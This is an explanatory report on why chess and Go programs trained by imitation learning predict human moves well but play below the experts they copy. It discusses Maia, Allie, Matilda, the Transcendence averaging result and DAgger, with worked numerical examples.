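# Why imitation learning predicts human actions but falls short of expert strength, and whether human-like AI must be weaker

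## Predicting a player and playing as well as one

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act from records of what people did. Engineers use it where human examples are plentiful, as in driving, board games and written language. A model trained this way can predict human choices better than any rival method and still do the task worse than the skilled people it copied. Programs that learn without human examples have beaten the best players at chess and Go, often with moves that experts find hard to follow. Designers therefore seem to face a tradeoff between human-like behavior and strong performance, though researchers disagree about how far this is true.

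Much of the evidence comes from chess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) chose it for *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* because programs had surpassed every human player by 2005, people still played more than a billion games online in 2019, and the servers record each position, each move and the time each player took. Every player also has a rating. Researchers can therefore measure both how often a program chooses the move a person made and how well the same program plays.

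### What an imitator learns from one position

Take a position in which Black has just captured a white knight. White can take back with a pawn, take back with the queen, or give a check that looks strong and loses a rook. Suppose that a hundred players of similar skill have faced this position, that sixty took with the pawn, thirty took with the queen and ten gave the check, and that the queen capture is in fact the best move. (The numbers are invented.)

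Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A neural network receives the position and returns a probability for each legal move. A rule of this kind, from situations to probabilities over actions, is a policy, and the policy that behaviour cloning produces is an imitation policy. Training adjusts the network so as to lower its cross-entropy loss, which for a position s and a human move a is

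loss = −log p(a | s),

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the move the human played. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained their chess model Allie on this quantity, among others, over 91 million games. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the pawn capture a probability of 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.51 when a player makes that move, and a network that gave it 0.05 incurs a loss of 3.0. Over the hundred players the average loss reaches its minimum, about 0.90, when the network's probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to the quality of a move. The losing check gets its tenth because a tenth of the players gave it.

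Researchers score the finished model on games that they kept out of training. The average of the same loss on those games is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. Move-matching accuracy is cruder: the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. In the example the best possible accuracy is 60%, which a model reaches by naming the pawn capture every time. This is why Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, put the ceiling on accuracy far below 100%; even one player, shown the same position twice, will not always choose the same move. The two measures can also improve at different rates. Maia-2 gained almost two percentage points of accuracy on the best earlier model, while on another test set its perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07. (Perplexity is the negative log-likelihood put through an exponential; a value of 4 corresponds to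 the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves.)

Two further tools are easiest to see with the hundred players set beside other policies.

| White's move | The hundred players | The same policy at temperature 0.5 | A strong engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn takes back | 60% | 78% | 9% |
| Queen takes back (best) | 30% | 20% | 90% |
| Check that loses a rook | 10% | 2% | 1% |

Temperature, T, is a setting for how the program picks a move. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, it plays each move as often as people did. Below 1, the most likely moves become more likely, and near zero the program almost always plays the most likely one. In the example, a low temperature all but removes both the losing check and the queen capture, so the program avoids the worst move but also misses the best one.

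KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For human frequencies h and a model's probabilities p, it is the sum of h × log(h/p) over all moves, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Using the engine's column to predict the hundred players would give an average loss of 1.94. The minimum is 0.90, and the difference of 1.04 is the KL divergence of the players from the engine. (Swapping the two distributions gives a different number.) Lowering the cross-entropy loss therefore moves the model towards the human distribution. A program can also use the divergence from an imitation policy as a penalty, which it subtracts from expected value when looking for the best moves. The imitation policy is then called the anchor policy.

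### Where strength comes from

A player's strength is measured by the results of their games. The Elo system fits ratings to these results so that a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76. Human ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Lichess, the free online platform that most of the chess data come from, uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2. In 2020, the mean Lichess rating was 1525, and one player in ten was rated above 2000. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so a 1900 on Lichess doesn't indicate the same strength as a 1900 elsewhere.

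The strongest programs are so strong partly because of self-play, which behaviour cloning leaves out. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from who won, without using any human games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi this way, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero uses the same method. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play.

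The other is search, which means working out the consequences of a move before playing it. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows one line of moves at a time, preferring moves that have led to good results so far and moves that its policy rates as likely but that it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, a second output of the network, the value function, estimates who is winning, and the program updates its estimates for every move along the line. After many passes, it plays the move it has tried most often. AlphaZero examines tens of thousands to millions of positions per move, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the example, search would expose the check because following the line a few moves further shows that the rook is lost.

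### The Maia networks and their shortfall

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's paper introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks. Each learned from about 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The networks used AlphaZero's design, but they learned from human games instead of self-play and chose moves without search. The test excluded the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than thirty seconds left. Each network's best accuracy at predicting players' moves was between 50.8% and 52.9%, while no other engine tested exceeded 46%. Each network was most accurate for players at or just above the level it had learned from, so the networks had learned something specific to each skill level.

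Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, reported that every Maia network plays above the rating band of the players it learned from. They compared the 1100 network to a committee whose members' individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The project's code page, *maia chess*, repeats the claim for all the networks. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, agreed about the weakest network but not the strongest. They found that training on better players improved the networks by much less than the difference in strength between those players. The 1900 network fell "hundreds of Elo short" of the people it imitated, except in bullet chess, where a player has about a minute for the whole game.

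The bots' own ratings support Jacob and colleagues. Lichess profiles list rapid ratings of 1513 for the 1100 network (on an undated profile), 1662 for the 1500 network, and between 1751 and 1761 for the 1900 network. From the lowest network to the highest, the human players' ratings rise by 800 points and the bots' by about 240. The weakest bot is rated about 360 points above the middle of its band, and the strongest nearly 200 below. These ratings are snapshots and deserve some caution, since a bot's rating depends on who plays it, and opponents can repeat a winning line against a program that always answers a position with the same move. These effects might explain part of the strongest bot's deficit, but they would not easily explain why the weakest bot's surplus shrinks so steadily as the networks' rating bands rise.

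The same thing had happened earlier in Go. Several groups trained networks on a collection of professional games, and these networks predicted the professional's move in 54.7% to 57.7% of test positions. A network that Jacob and colleagues trained on about 73,000 games played from 1900 to 2014 reached 57.8%. Yet programs that played by imitation alone had not risen past the middle of the expert range on the Go servers, even though they learned from the games of some of the best players in the world.

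All of these networks are now old. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) presents a model that also takes clock times as input. In blitz games from May 2026, it predicted the human move 57.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3, the previous best. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested Maia-3 on another set of games, where the original Maias predict 51.6% of moves.

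### Three points of accuracy

A gap in strength of this size can hide inside a small gap in accuracy, and a little arithmetic shows how. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it costs the player at least ten percentage points of winning probability. Imagine an expert who blunders on 2% of moves, and an imitator that matches the expert's level everywhere except that it blunders on 5%. Over a game in which each makes 40 moves, the chance of at least one blunder is

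1 − 0.98^40 = 55% for the expert, and
1 − 0.95^40 = 87% for the imitator.

The expert plays nearly half of all games without a blunder, while the imitator does so in about one in eight. But the imitator's extra blunders affect three moves in a hundred, so they can lower its prediction accuracy by at most three percentage points. For comparison, the best accuracies of the weakest and strongest Maia models differ by about two points.

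The calculation treats moves as independent, but blunders cluster in hard positions and when time is short, and weak opponents leave many of them unpunished. The general point still holds, because accuracy counts every position and every mismatch equally. A model that plays a sound move different from the human's is marked wrong just like a model that gives away its queen. Game results depend on the few positions where a mistake does serious damage. Even in some of those positions, the human's move is easy to predict. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, all the models were more accurate when one move was clearly best, which the researchers attributed to the good move often being an obvious one, such as a recapture.

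A stronger model can also be a worse predictor, because predicting people well in time trouble requires playing badly when they do. Dziwniel and Lu trained two models that differed mainly in whether they received the clock times, and compared them on positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left. The humans blundered in 11.6% of these positions, the model with the clock in 11.4%, and the model without it in 9.5%. The model without the clock was therefore stronger in these positions, but it predicted the humans less accurately (56.6% against 59.1%).

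### What "human-like" can mean

Writers use the word for at least three properties, and evidence for one often gets cited for another.

A system may predict what people do. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood measure this, and it is the most exact of the three because it compares decisions one at a time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that equal overall scores are no substitute, because a person and a program can be right equally often but on different cases. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to everything an opponent might notice, including how long the program waits before a move and when it resigns.

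A system may instead be able to coordinate with people. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the convention human drivers already use, even if it might have learned a different one by practising against copies of itself. The car can do this without predicting each driver's every movement. It needs to get the convention right, but small errors elsewhere may not matter.

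A system may also be human-like in the sense that people can understand it and learn from it. Tang and colleagues complain that players who compare their game with an engine's choices can easily see how near-perfect play would have been better, but can hardly see how to reach that level. Good prediction does not guarantee that people can learn from a system either. A network that reproduces the losing check for one player in ten models those players accurately but does not explain why the check fails.

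"Human-like" best describes the predictive property, and "human-compatible" best describes the other two. A program could be strong and easy to work with while making moves that few people would have chosen, and a program that predicts people closely could still be a poor partner.

There are four current explanations for the gap between prediction and strength, and some are compatible. The first is that strong players calculate before they choose, while an imitator that answers immediately copies the choice without the calculation. The second is that the imitator learns from its training data a blend of many people's play, including their errors. The third is that the best moves are often ones people do not find, so a system that becomes strong enough must become less like them. Some researchers disagree with the third and offer a fourth explanation, that the conflict comes from the methods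 in use. They argue that search kept close to a human policy can make a system both stronger and better at predicting human moves.

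## The view that imitators lack the expert's calculation

*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes calculation in chess as picking some candidate moves, imagining the replies and counter-replies to each, judging the positions at the end of these lines and then choosing a move. The game record contains only the chosen move. According to the first of the four views, this is why an imitation policy plays worse than the people it predicts.

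Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert meets the same kind of bishop sacrifice in 300 games. The sacrifice wins in 100 of them, because of some detail that matters only six half-moves later, and loses a piece in the other 200. The expert works this out each time and sacrifices only when it wins. A network that cannot tell the two groups apart minimises its loss by giving the sacrifice a probability of one third in all 300 positions. If the program always plays the most probable move, it chooses the quiet alternative every time. This matches the expert in 67% of the positions, a high score for a chess predictor, but misses all 100 winning sacrifices. If the program instead samples its moves from the probabilities, it sacrifices about 100 times, and about 67 of those sacrifices lose a piece.

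Training on more games would help where the deciding details recur often enough for the network to learn them, but much less where the answer depends on a line nobody has played. If this explanation is right, two changes that researchers have tried should help. Giving a predictor the results of a calculation should improve its predictions, most of all for the strongest players, and letting an imitator calculate for itself should make it stronger, even without new examples.

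### Recognition and calculation in chess players

For a long time, psychologists tended to attribute chess skill more to perception than to calculation. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* lists his participants as six grandmasters and sixteen weaker players. The groups considered a similar number of moves, and skill had only a slight effect on how far ahead they looked. But differences in perception were already clear after five seconds, according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*.

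William Chase and Herbert Simon built on this in 1973 when they proposed that experts store "chunks" in long-term memory, which are groups of pieces that often occur together, along with the moves that usually suit them. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* quotes their claim that "the patterns that masters perceive will suggest good moves to them".

These findings give only weak support to the idea that an imitator can match masters without calculating. A network that turns a position into a move in one pass does roughly what Chase and Simon thought a master does at a glance, and if masters search no further than weaker players, that suggests search isn't what sets them apart. But de Groot compared people who all calculated, so a program that did not calculate at all could fall short of every one of them. A stronger player can also examine as many moves as a weaker one but choose better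 moves to examine and judge the results more accurately. The evidence is thin too. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* reports criticism of de Groot's small sample, his statistics and his choice of participants, and a study of 22 people would miss all but large differences.

The strongest Maia network plays worse than the players it imitates, but the weakest does not. If players of all levels calculated equally well, a lack of calculation should weaken every Maia network by about the same amount. The calculation view can therefore explain the difference only if stronger players calculate more accurately, even if their calculations aren't longer.

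### Matilda: a predictor that receives an engine's calculations

Carlson (2026) built *Matilda*, a predictor that keeps recognition and calculation in separate parts. Maia-3, the human-move predictor from the previous section, handles recognition. Its weights stay fixed, and it supplies the 16 moves it rates most likely. The chess engine Stockfish then searches those moves. A small network takes Maia-3's output along with Stockfish's evaluation of each move, how much worse it is than the best candidate, and its rank, and computes a correction to each move's probability. Every correction is zero before training, so Matilda starts identical to Maia-3. Training lowers the loss on human moves, so following Stockfish improves Matilda's predictions only where people chose the same move.

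Even for players rated above 3000, Maia-3's 16 candidates include the move actually played 99.7% of the time. Sixteen is a generous list, but the figure shows that Maia-3 rarely leaves out the player's move. Its weakness is in choosing among the candidates. Carlson tested Matilda on about 1.56 million decisions from Lichess games, excluding engine accounts and players Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules.

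| Players' Lichess rating | Fall in negative log-likelihood, blitz and rapid | Same, blitz only | Part due to engine data in a smaller paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | 0.4% | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 18.5% | 9.6% |

In the top band, the loss fell from 1.165 to 0.910, equivalent to narrowing the choice from 3.2 equally likely moves to 2.5. Blitz games give a fairer comparison because Maia-3 trained only on blitz, and in those games top-band accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

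Some of this could have come from the extra games of strong players that Matilda trained on. To check, Carlson trained two copies of the small network with the same data, random seed and schedule, but blanked out the engine's numbers in one of them. The blanked copy improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5% in each band. The last column of the table gives the other copy's advantage over it. When Carlson replaced Stockfish with Leela, which searches differently, the advantages were 2.5%, 5.1% and 6.6%. He ran these tests at a smaller scale and warns against reading the results as shares of the full model's gains, but they show that the engine's numbers matter, and matter more as players get stronger.

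It is harder to establish whether engine evaluations matter because strong players calculate. Carlson's best evidence comes from positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a clear mistake, at least a pawn worse than the best candidate. When the player found the engine's top move instead, the engine data cut the prediction loss by 41%. These cases made up fewer than 2% of decisions but contributed 38% of the net improvement. A larger contribution came from positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move was sound and the player still chose the engine's move. Where players chose something else, about half the time, the engine data made the predictions slightly worse. Matilda has learned that very strong players often find the best move. An engine's evaluation would help predict their choice whether they calculated the move or recognised it at once.

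The Go results are ambiguous in the same way. Carlson repeated the experiment with the Go engine KataGo, and its search improved predictions of professional moves by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The earlier games were played before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so those professionals had not memorised the moves from engines, but they could still have recognised them. For strong amateurs the gain was about zero, but KataGo had searched their positions less thoroughly, so the contrast with professionals is weaker evidence.

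If the calculation view is right, Matilda's improvement should be larger when players have more time to think. Among the strongest players, it was larger in rapid games (32%) than in blitz (18%). But across all players above 2500, it was larger with under ten seconds on the clock (4.1%) than with over a minute (2.6%). Neither comparison is conclusive, because Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 without rapid games or moves made in time trouble, so it had more to gain from correction in rapid games and in time trouble.

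The headline figures have further limits. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who trained each model once. The top band contains 105 players, ten of whom supplied 39% of its decisions, although predictions improved for 91% of the players individually. In that band, Maia-3 also had little basis for telling a 2700 player from a 3200 player, because its training data put all players above 2600 into one group, with no more games than any single 100-point band below. Some of the improvement from the engine data may come from filling this gap in the base model.

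The small gains at 2500–2800 are very weak evidence about calculation at that level, because Carlson had engine data for the rapid games in that range but almost none for the blitz games, which are the majority. In the rapid games between 2700 and 2800, the improvement was 6.8%, though these games are also outside what Maia-3 had learned.

### Allie: an imitator that searches

Matilda borrows the judgement of an engine that is far better than any player. Allie, the model of Zhang and colleagues, does its own calculating with judgement learned from people. Its network has three outputs: the next move, the number of seconds a person would think about it, and who is likely to win. It learned all three from human games alone. When Allie searches, it runs Monte Carlo tree search with these outputs, and the number of simulated lines is

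N = c × t,

rounded down, where t is the predicted thinking time in seconds and c is a constant that brings the average to 50 lines per move. A recapture gets almost no search and a difficult decision gets a good deal. People seem to ration their own effort in a similar way, as the title of *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* puts it.

Zhang and colleagues had several versions play 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600. They grouped the opponents into 200-point bands and compared each version's level of play with the average rating of the people it faced. The skill gap is the average of these differences.

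| Version | How it chooses a move | Average skill gap | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The likeliest move of a 2500-rated player | 328 | 2260 |
| Maia | The network nearest the player's rating | 146 | 2138 |
| Policy only | A draw from the predicted human moves | 127 | 2136 |
| Standard search | 50 lines for every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 50 lines on average, by predicted thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

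The greedy version's large average gap is partly by design, because it imitates a 2500-rated player whoever the opponent is. Its result in the last column is more useful. Always choosing the most likely move added 124 points over sampling moves at random from the same network, so some of the policy's weakness came from random sampling. Adaptive search added another 268 points without changes to the network or new human examples. Without search, the policy scored only 11% against players rated above 2400.

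Standard search used the same computing budget as adaptive search but performed 210 points worse against the top band, so where a program calculates seems to matter as well as how much. If the games were spread evenly, each version played fewer than 200 against each band, which gives each rating a margin of error of roughly 50 points either way. The differences in the last column are much larger than that, but the difference between average gaps of 49 and 80 is less certain.

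Search improved prediction much less, raising Allie's move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Adaptive search predicted moves better than the plain policy only for players rated 2300 and above. This is consistent with the calculation view, since a large gain in strength need not show up in accuracy. But Maia-3 reaches 57.1% on the same test set without search, so a better network architecture and more recent data improved prediction seven times as much as search did. For most players and most moves, the imitators' remaining errors must have causes other than missing calculation.

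Allie's success does not show that its search resembles human thought, either. Opponents complained that it sometimes took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable, and that it blundered late in games. The search also stays mathematically close to the human policy it starts from. On the fourth view, this closeness explains the 2022 results of Jacob and colleagues in chess and Go.

### Strong play in a single pass

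Some networks play chess well without searching during play, so such search is not essential. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on the evaluations of a searching engine. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. The engine calculates while producing the training data, and the network learns to estimate the result. For this reason, Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, described the work as distilling a search algorithm into a network.

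Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, which has the same basic architecture as Maia-3, on games that Leela had played against itself. Leela examined 600 positions for each move in those games, and Leela-CF learned to reproduce how the search had distributed them among the possible moves. One version, Leela-CF-policy, simply plays the move with the highest probability. It reached 2374 Elo (±37) in a pool of programs where the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues reached 2299, and it solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles.

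Leela-CF-policy is also an imitator, in that it copies recorded choices and answers in one pass. It differs from a network like Maia-3 mainly in its labels, the answers attached to the training positions. A human game supplies one move per position, which may be a mistake, while Leela's search supplies a weight for every move it considered, based on far more calculation than a blitz player can do. With enough such labels, a network could learn the details that decide whether the bishop sacrifice in the example works. Playing strength therefore depends on the quality of the labels as well as on search during play, and an imitator need not be weak.

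These networks are weaker than some descriptions suggest. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. They also note that the ratings of 2895 and 2299 belong to the same program in different player pools. Puzzle scores can also mislead. A Leela network they trained on puzzles alone made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo.

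A small amount of search during play still helps. Ruoss and colleagues' network evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best move, which is a search one move deep. When Leela-CF does the same, its rating rises from 2374 to 2466 and its share of unsolved puzzles falls from 6.5% to 2.8%. With a full tree search, versions of Leela that used these networks have beaten Stockfish in tournaments.

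*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) offers a reason why such a short check can help so much. It examines an earlier Leela network with 15 layers and reads off the move the network would have chosen after each one. Previous research had shown that this network represents future moves internally and uses them, so even a single pass involves some looking ahead. In thousands of puzzles, however, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was a safer, wrong one. In 97% of these cases, the network's own value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the wrong one, so looking one move ahead would have exposed nearly all of the errors. Recognition and calculation are therefore hard to separate inside these networks, and a right move found partway through a pass does not always become the move played.

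Training on a search's choices does not guarantee strong play. In *Learning-Based Decision Making in a Competitive Card Game*, Loós (2026) trained a network on 673,619 decisions by a tournament-winning card-game bot that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The copy matched its teacher's choice about 59% of the time, and larger networks did no better. It won 12% of its games against the teacher. Loós concludes that the teacher's choices depend on future states that the copy cannot see, which is close to the calculation view. But Leela-CF also learned from a teacher that searched. Compared with Leela-CF, the card-game copy had far fewer parameters and learned only which action the teacher took, not the weights the search gave to the others. These differences may have contributed to its weakness, as may small errors that build up over a game, which the next view discusses.

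### An experiment to separate labels from search

Comparing Maia-3 with Leela-CF is close to a controlled comparison of their labels, but the two networks also differ in size and in the positions they learned from. A cleaner experiment would train three networks of the same size on the same positions from human games. One would learn the moves people played, another the moves that Allie's adaptive search selects, and the third would learn from a strong engine's search. Each would then play rated people in the same pool, both with a single pass per move and with a fixed amount of search.

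The network trained on Allie's choices matters most because its labels add calculation without adding an engine's judgement. If it matched the strength of Allie's searching version in a single pass, the results of calculation could be stored in advance, and the imitator's problem would lie in its labels. If its strength fell towards that of the plain policy, especially in positions unlike those in training, some of the calculation would have to happen during play. The network trained on engine labels would show how much more strength comes from better judgement.

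A version of this test for prediction would take less computation with Matilda, which accepts evaluations from any source. Someone could replace Stockfish's search with the single-pass evaluations of a network like Leela-CF and retrain the small network on the same games. If most of the improvement above 2800 survived, Maia-3's shortfall would be in evaluating moves. If the improvement disappeared, there would be a much stronger case that strong players' calculation accounts for the difference.

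## The view that imitation copies an average of people and their errors

On the second view, the most important difference between Maia-3 and Leela-CF is the moves they learned to copy. Human game records contain both good moves and mistakes, made by many people who play differently, and behaviour cloning copies the whole mixture.

### What the loss counts

Cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on how good a move is, as the losing check in the first example showed. It also weights positions by how often they occur, regardless of how much is at stake.

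Suppose, with invented numbers, that one position in five offers two equally good developing moves, and that one position in a hundred contains a trap that the player avoids with the only safe move. Further training could raise the network's probability for the player's move from 0.50 to 0.55 in the harmless positions, or from 0.50 to 0.95 in the dangerous ones. The average loss would fall by

0.20 × log(0.55/0.50) = 0.019 for the harmless positions, and
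0.01 × log(0.95/0.50) = 0.006 for the traps.

A slightly better guess about a choice that doesn't matter therefore reduces the loss three times as much as learning to avoid the trap almost every time. A network with unlimited capacity and data would make both improvements, but a real network has to predict some choices less well, and doing so on the traps adds less to the loss.

### Why a sample from the mixture cannot beat the best player

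Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outperform everyone whose decisions it learned from. They call all of these people experts, however weak they are. In their idealised setting there are k experts, and one of them, chosen at random, supplies the move for each training position. Expert i plays move a in position s with probability f_i(a | s). With unlimited data, the policy that minimises cross-entropy is the average of the experts:

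f(a | s) = [f_1(a | s) + … + f_k(a | s)] / k.

Let R(f) be the expected reward of a policy that draws its moves from f. Expected reward is a sum over moves, each weighted by its probability, so averaging the policies also averages their rewards:

R(f) = [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ the largest R(f_i).

An average cannot exceed its largest term, which completes the proof. At a temperature of 1, the imitator earns the experts' average reward, which equals the best expert's reward only if all the experts are equally good.

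The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to label any given position. If endgame specialists supplied most of the endgame moves and opening specialists most of the opening moves, the mixture would give each group more weight in the phase it plays best, and sampling moves from it could produce stronger play than any individual expert's. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection.

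Designers can also try to weight experts by ability. *REALM* (2026) points out that behaviour cloning treats all demonstrators as equally expert. Most remedies need extra information, such as confidence scores or a list of known experts, but *REALM* uses only the identity of the person who supplied each label. It models every label as a blend of the best answer and a uniformly random guess, and estimates from the data how much each person guesses. The Maia networks use a cruder method, in which each network learns from one rating band but still averages the players within it.

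Averaging alone cannot explain why some imitators play worse than the average of the people they copy, as Allie did against its strongest opponents when it played without search. Part of the answer may be that the proof covers single decisions, while a game is a long series of them. If half the players blunder on 1% of their moves and the other half on 5%, the careful players get through 40 moves without a blunder 67% of the time and the careless ones 13%, for an average of 40%. A network that is given only the current position and samples each move independently blunders on 3% of moves, so it gets through 40 moves without a blunder only 30% of the time. It plays as if a careful or careless player were picked at random for each move. Players in a 100-point rating band differ much less than this, so the effect on a Maia network should be small.

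### Low temperature as a vote

Near a temperature of zero, the program plays the move that the largest share of experts would have played. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore describe low temperature as a majority vote. Whether voting helps depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. The following example, again with invented numbers, compares two kinds of position.

| What the players do | Best move at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
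|---|---|---|---|
| 60% find the best move, 40% divide evenly among ten errors | 60% | 96% | 100% |
| 40% find the best move, 60% make the same error | 40% | 31% | 0% |

If all positions were like those in the top row, and each player found the best move 60% of the time, the vote would always be right and the program would beat every player it learned from. The program would lose to all of them if every position were like those in the bottom row, because the vote would always be wrong. The knight capture at the start of the report belongs with the bottom row because most players chose the pawn.

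The best move can be the most common choice without being the majority choice. Suppose one player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise attacks too early, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise retreats. In their average, the best move has 40% and each error has 30%, so choosing the most common move gives the best move even though both players are usually wrong.

One of the paper's theorems covers an extreme case of this idea, in which specialists always play the best move in their own area and choose completely at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, the best move gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and every other move gets 0.03. The vote is then right in every position, although nine of the ten specialists know nothing about it. Real players are unlikely to err at random. Someone who doesn't understand a position usually plays a natural-looking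 move, and other people who don't understand it are drawn to the same one. *REALM* also models poor labels as random guesses, so shared mistakes are a problem for it too.

### Chess models that outplayed their training data

To test the idea, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained several networks called ChessFormer on Lichess games from 2023. Each network had about 50 million parameters and was trained only on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the network. It was given each game as a string of characters and learned to continue the string, without access to the board or the rules. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, whose own ratings they had estimated from games against the Maia bots. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

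At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass their caps, which is consistent with the proof. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature. Raising the cap from 1000 to 1500 therefore added little or nothing to the model's strength. Similarly, the Maia bots' ratings rise much less than those of the players they copy.

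The gain from voting was concentrated in a few positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model played against the weakest Stockfish level and compared each of its moves with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature increased the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. These results are consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder, each at a different moment.

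Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. As evidence, they measured the entropy of players' move choices in common positions. Entropy is highest when all legal moves are equally popular, and its average fell as the rating cap rose.

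The measurement supports their explanation only weakly. It covers positions that occurred more than a hundred times, mainly in openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once. High entropy also doesn't guarantee that the vote is right. If 40% of players make the same error, 20% find the best move and the rest scatter, the vote picks the error even though the choices are diverse. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, without the board position as input, may be unable to play much better than 1500 whoever it learns from. The three models all ended up near or below that level, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

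According to a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, low temperature lets a model outperform its sources only if their errors are uncorrelated. Even then, it removes errors but does not find moves that no player would have found. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that their experiments show no new abstract reasoning.

Voting, which means always playing the most probable move, recovers part of the strength that strong imitators lack. Against 2500-rated opponents, it closed about a third of Allie's gap, and search closed the rest. So at that level, either strong players share many of the remaining errors, or the network has not learned their choices accurately enough for its most probable move to match the one they play most often.

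### How small errors compound

An imitator can also end up in situations that its training data do not cover. A self-driving car that copies careful drivers learns mostly from cars in the middle of the lane. If it drifts slightly, it sees a view that was rare in its training data and makes a worse decision, which takes it further from the middle.

Ross and Bagnell put a bound on this effect in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let e be the chance that the imitator differs from the expert in a situation the expert would reach, and let each of T steps cost at most 1. The imitator's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

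T² × e.

A mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it, so the bound grows with the square of T. For T = 100 and e = 0.01, the bound is 100, the maximum possible, so it guarantees nothing. The actual damage depends on how well the imitator recovers. If it returns to the expert's path after every mistake, it averages one mistake in 100 steps. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the average is 37. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier example in which the imitator predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it was given the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to use its own prediction. Their formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes.

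Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), changes where the training examples come from:

1. The imitator learns from the expert's own runs.
2. It then acts for itself, while the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. These situations and answers join the training data, and the imitator learns again from the enlarged set.
4. The cycle repeats, and the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

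The excess cost is then at most about u × T × e, plus a constant, where e is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations the learners reached during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 1, the example gives one unit of excess cost instead of 100. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and reading handwritten words, and it outperformed earlier approaches on the two games.

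DAgger's guarantee requires an expert to label the situations the imitator reaches, and no one can ask the players in old game records to do this. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in line with u × T. The gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to T only if the expert can recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. A driver can usually steer back to the middle of the lane, but a chess master who takes over a game when a queen down will usually lose to a competent opponent. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of mistake that decides chess games.

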